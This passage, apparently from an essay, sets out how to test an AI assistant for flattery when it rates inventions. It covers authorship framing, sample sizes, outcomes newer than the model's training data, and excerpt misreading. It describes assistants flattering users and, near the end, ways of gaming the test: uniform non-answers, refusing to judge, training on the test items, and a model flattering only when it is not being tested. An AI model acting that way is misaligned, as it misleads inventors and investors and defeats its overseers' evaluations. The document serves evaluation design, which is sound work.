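In the authorship part, the assistant rates the same invention out of ten in separate chats, where the user introduces it as "my invention", "my friend's invention" or "my rival's invention". Everything else should stay the same, including the description and any test results. The friend's version is the main comparison. A higher score for the user's version suggests flattery, and so does a lower score for the rival's, since an inventor may enjoy hearing that a competitor's product is bad. Without the friend's version, the test couldn't show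 whether the assistant had raised the user's score or lowered the rival's.

The developer should also ask the assistant for an invention's chance of success in one chat and its chance of failure in another, as in *OptimismBench*, and check whether the two add up to 100%.

### How many inventions?

Suppose a developer wants to detect an average authorship effect of 0.3 points. For each invention, the developer subtracts the friend's score from the user's. These differences vary from one invention to another, and suppose their standard deviation is 1 point. The number of inventions needed is about

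((1.96 + 0.84) × 1 / 0.3)² ≈ 87

The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning it would detect a real effect of this size four times out of five. To detect an effect half as large, the developer would need four times as many inventions, or about 350. Comparing all three versions with each other increases the risk of a false alarm, and a simple correction for this raises the number of inventions needed from 87 to about 116.

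The developer can test fewer inventions by collecting several answers about each version. Suppose 60% of the variance in those differences comes from the assistant's randomness rather than the inventions. If the developer averages five answers for each version, this part shrinks to a fifth, the total variance falls from 1 to 0.52, and about 45 inventions are enough. The assistant has to write 450 answers instead of 174, but answers are much easier to get than well-documented inventions. Asking 87 times about one invention, such as a laptop clip, wouldn't work because the result might not apply to other inventions.

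### Outcomes the model can't remember

A zero authorship effect shows only that the assistant treats people alike. It could still be equally wrong about everyone's inventions, so the test also needs to compare its verdicts with real outcomes.

The outcomes have to be newer than the model's training data. Anthropic gives June 2026 as the knowledge cutoff for Fable 5.1, so a test of that model in December 2026 has less than six months of outcomes. Laboratory results are the easiest to get in that time. The test could also use crowdfunding campaigns that opened before the cutoff and closed after it, although raising money doesn't prove that a device works. For sales, the developer could record forecasts now and score them in a few years. The model will be out of date by then, but the result would still show whether the training method produces accurate forecasts.

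The description must also predate the outcome. An inventor who rewrites a web page after a successful launch may leave hints of the success in it. If the assistant can search, the developer should block newer pages, as PatEx-Bench did with newer patents and papers.

The developer can then compare the assistant's squared error with that of a program that predicts the base rate for every invention. If the assistant's error is no lower, the reasoning in its explanations has not made its forecasts more accurate than the base rate.

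About 7% of the Canadian inventions reached the market, so a random sample of 100 might include only seven successes, too few to tell whether the assistant unfairly dismisses good ideas. The developer should add strong inventions, ideally obscure ones, because any model will recognise famous ones such as the ring-pull. Some could come in pairs that differ in one detail, such as the waste-heat clip and a clip with a battery and a good laboratory report. The assistant is too harsh if it rejects both and too generous if it praises both.

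Adding strong inventions makes success more common in the test than in the real world. This doesn't affect the comparison within each pair, but the developer has to give the added inventions less weight before checking calibration.

### The best answer and its best sentence

The developer can also measure how often repeated asking would get an invention a rave.

Suppose the assistant judges one weak invention 30 times and raves about it three times. The chance that ten answers picked from the 30 include at least one rave is

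1 − (20 × 19 × 18) / (30 × 29 × 28) ≈ 72%

The developer repeats this for every invention and averages the results separately for strong and weak inventions. The developer then no longer has to assume that all weak inventions get raves equally often.

Next, an editor takes the most favourable of ten answers and picks the excerpt that would look best on a crowdfunding page. The editor could be a person or another model, and should follow fixed rules, such as using at most 15 consecutive words. In a harsher version, the editor may also cut words from the middle. Strangers then read only the excerpt and estimate what the whole answer said. They could guess what chance of success the assistant gave, and whether it concluded that the invention was new, would work or would sell.

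Other strangers should read the complete answer, because people misread those too. Suppose the assistant gave the clip a 3% chance, readers of the whole answer guess 8% on average, and readers of the excerpt guess 35%. The excerpt then adds 27 points of error, and the remaining five come from the way the assistant wrote the full answer. (These figures are invented.)

An excerpt that makes readers too pessimistic also counts as an error. If the assistant gave a strong invention a 60% chance and people who read the excerpt guess 30%, the wording was unfair to the inventor. If the test ignored these errors, an assistant could pass by never writing a favourable sentence.

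The readers should be people, at least until someone shows that a model can predict their guesses. In Rehani and colleagues' study, models reliably identified the flattering chatbots but exaggerated how different those chatbots seemed to people, and this test depends on the size of the difference.

### What a developer could publish

A developer could publish each model's results in a small table like this one, which uses made-up numbers for a test of 60 strong and 60 weak inventions.

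| Result | Strong inventions | Weak inventions |
|---|---|---|
| Rave in one answer | 71% | 4% |
| Rave in at least one of ten answers | 88% | 19% |
| Error added by the excerpt | 6 points too low | 5 points too high |

The developer could add that the assistant rated users' own inventions 0.1 points higher than friends' inventions (95% interval −0.1 to 0.3). The developer should also give the date, the judge's error rates and the squared error compared with the base rate.

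An investor who finds a rave in a pitch deck could use this table. The rave favours "strong" by about 18 to 1 if the founder asked once, and by about 4.6 to 1 if the founder asked ten times. The investor doesn't know how often the founder asked, but even the lower ratio is much better than the 1.25 to 1 for ten tries under the earlier assumptions.

Publishing only some of the results would make the test easy to game. An assistant that gave every invention a 7% chance in the same sentence would show no authorship effect, never rave and never mislead anyone through an excerpt, so it would look perfect on those parts of the test. The scores for its forecasts and for its verdicts on strong inventions would reveal that it wasn't judging the inventions at all. Refusing to judge should also count as a failure, because otherwise the safest strategy would be never to give a verdict.

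A developer could also train the model on the test inventions. An outside group can make this harder by keeping the inventions secret and replacing them after each round. A model might also recognise a test and flatter only real inventors, which is harder to prevent. The outside group could write the questions in the style of real ones, with typing errors and stray details about the inventor's family, and check whether the scores differ from those for tidy questions. If they do, the developer should publish both sets of scores.

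Like the inventor, the developer is tempted to publish the most flattering result, because it can run the test on ten versions of a model or with ten different judges. It should therefore register the model, judge and scoring rules before the test begins, and let the outside group publish the results whatever they are.
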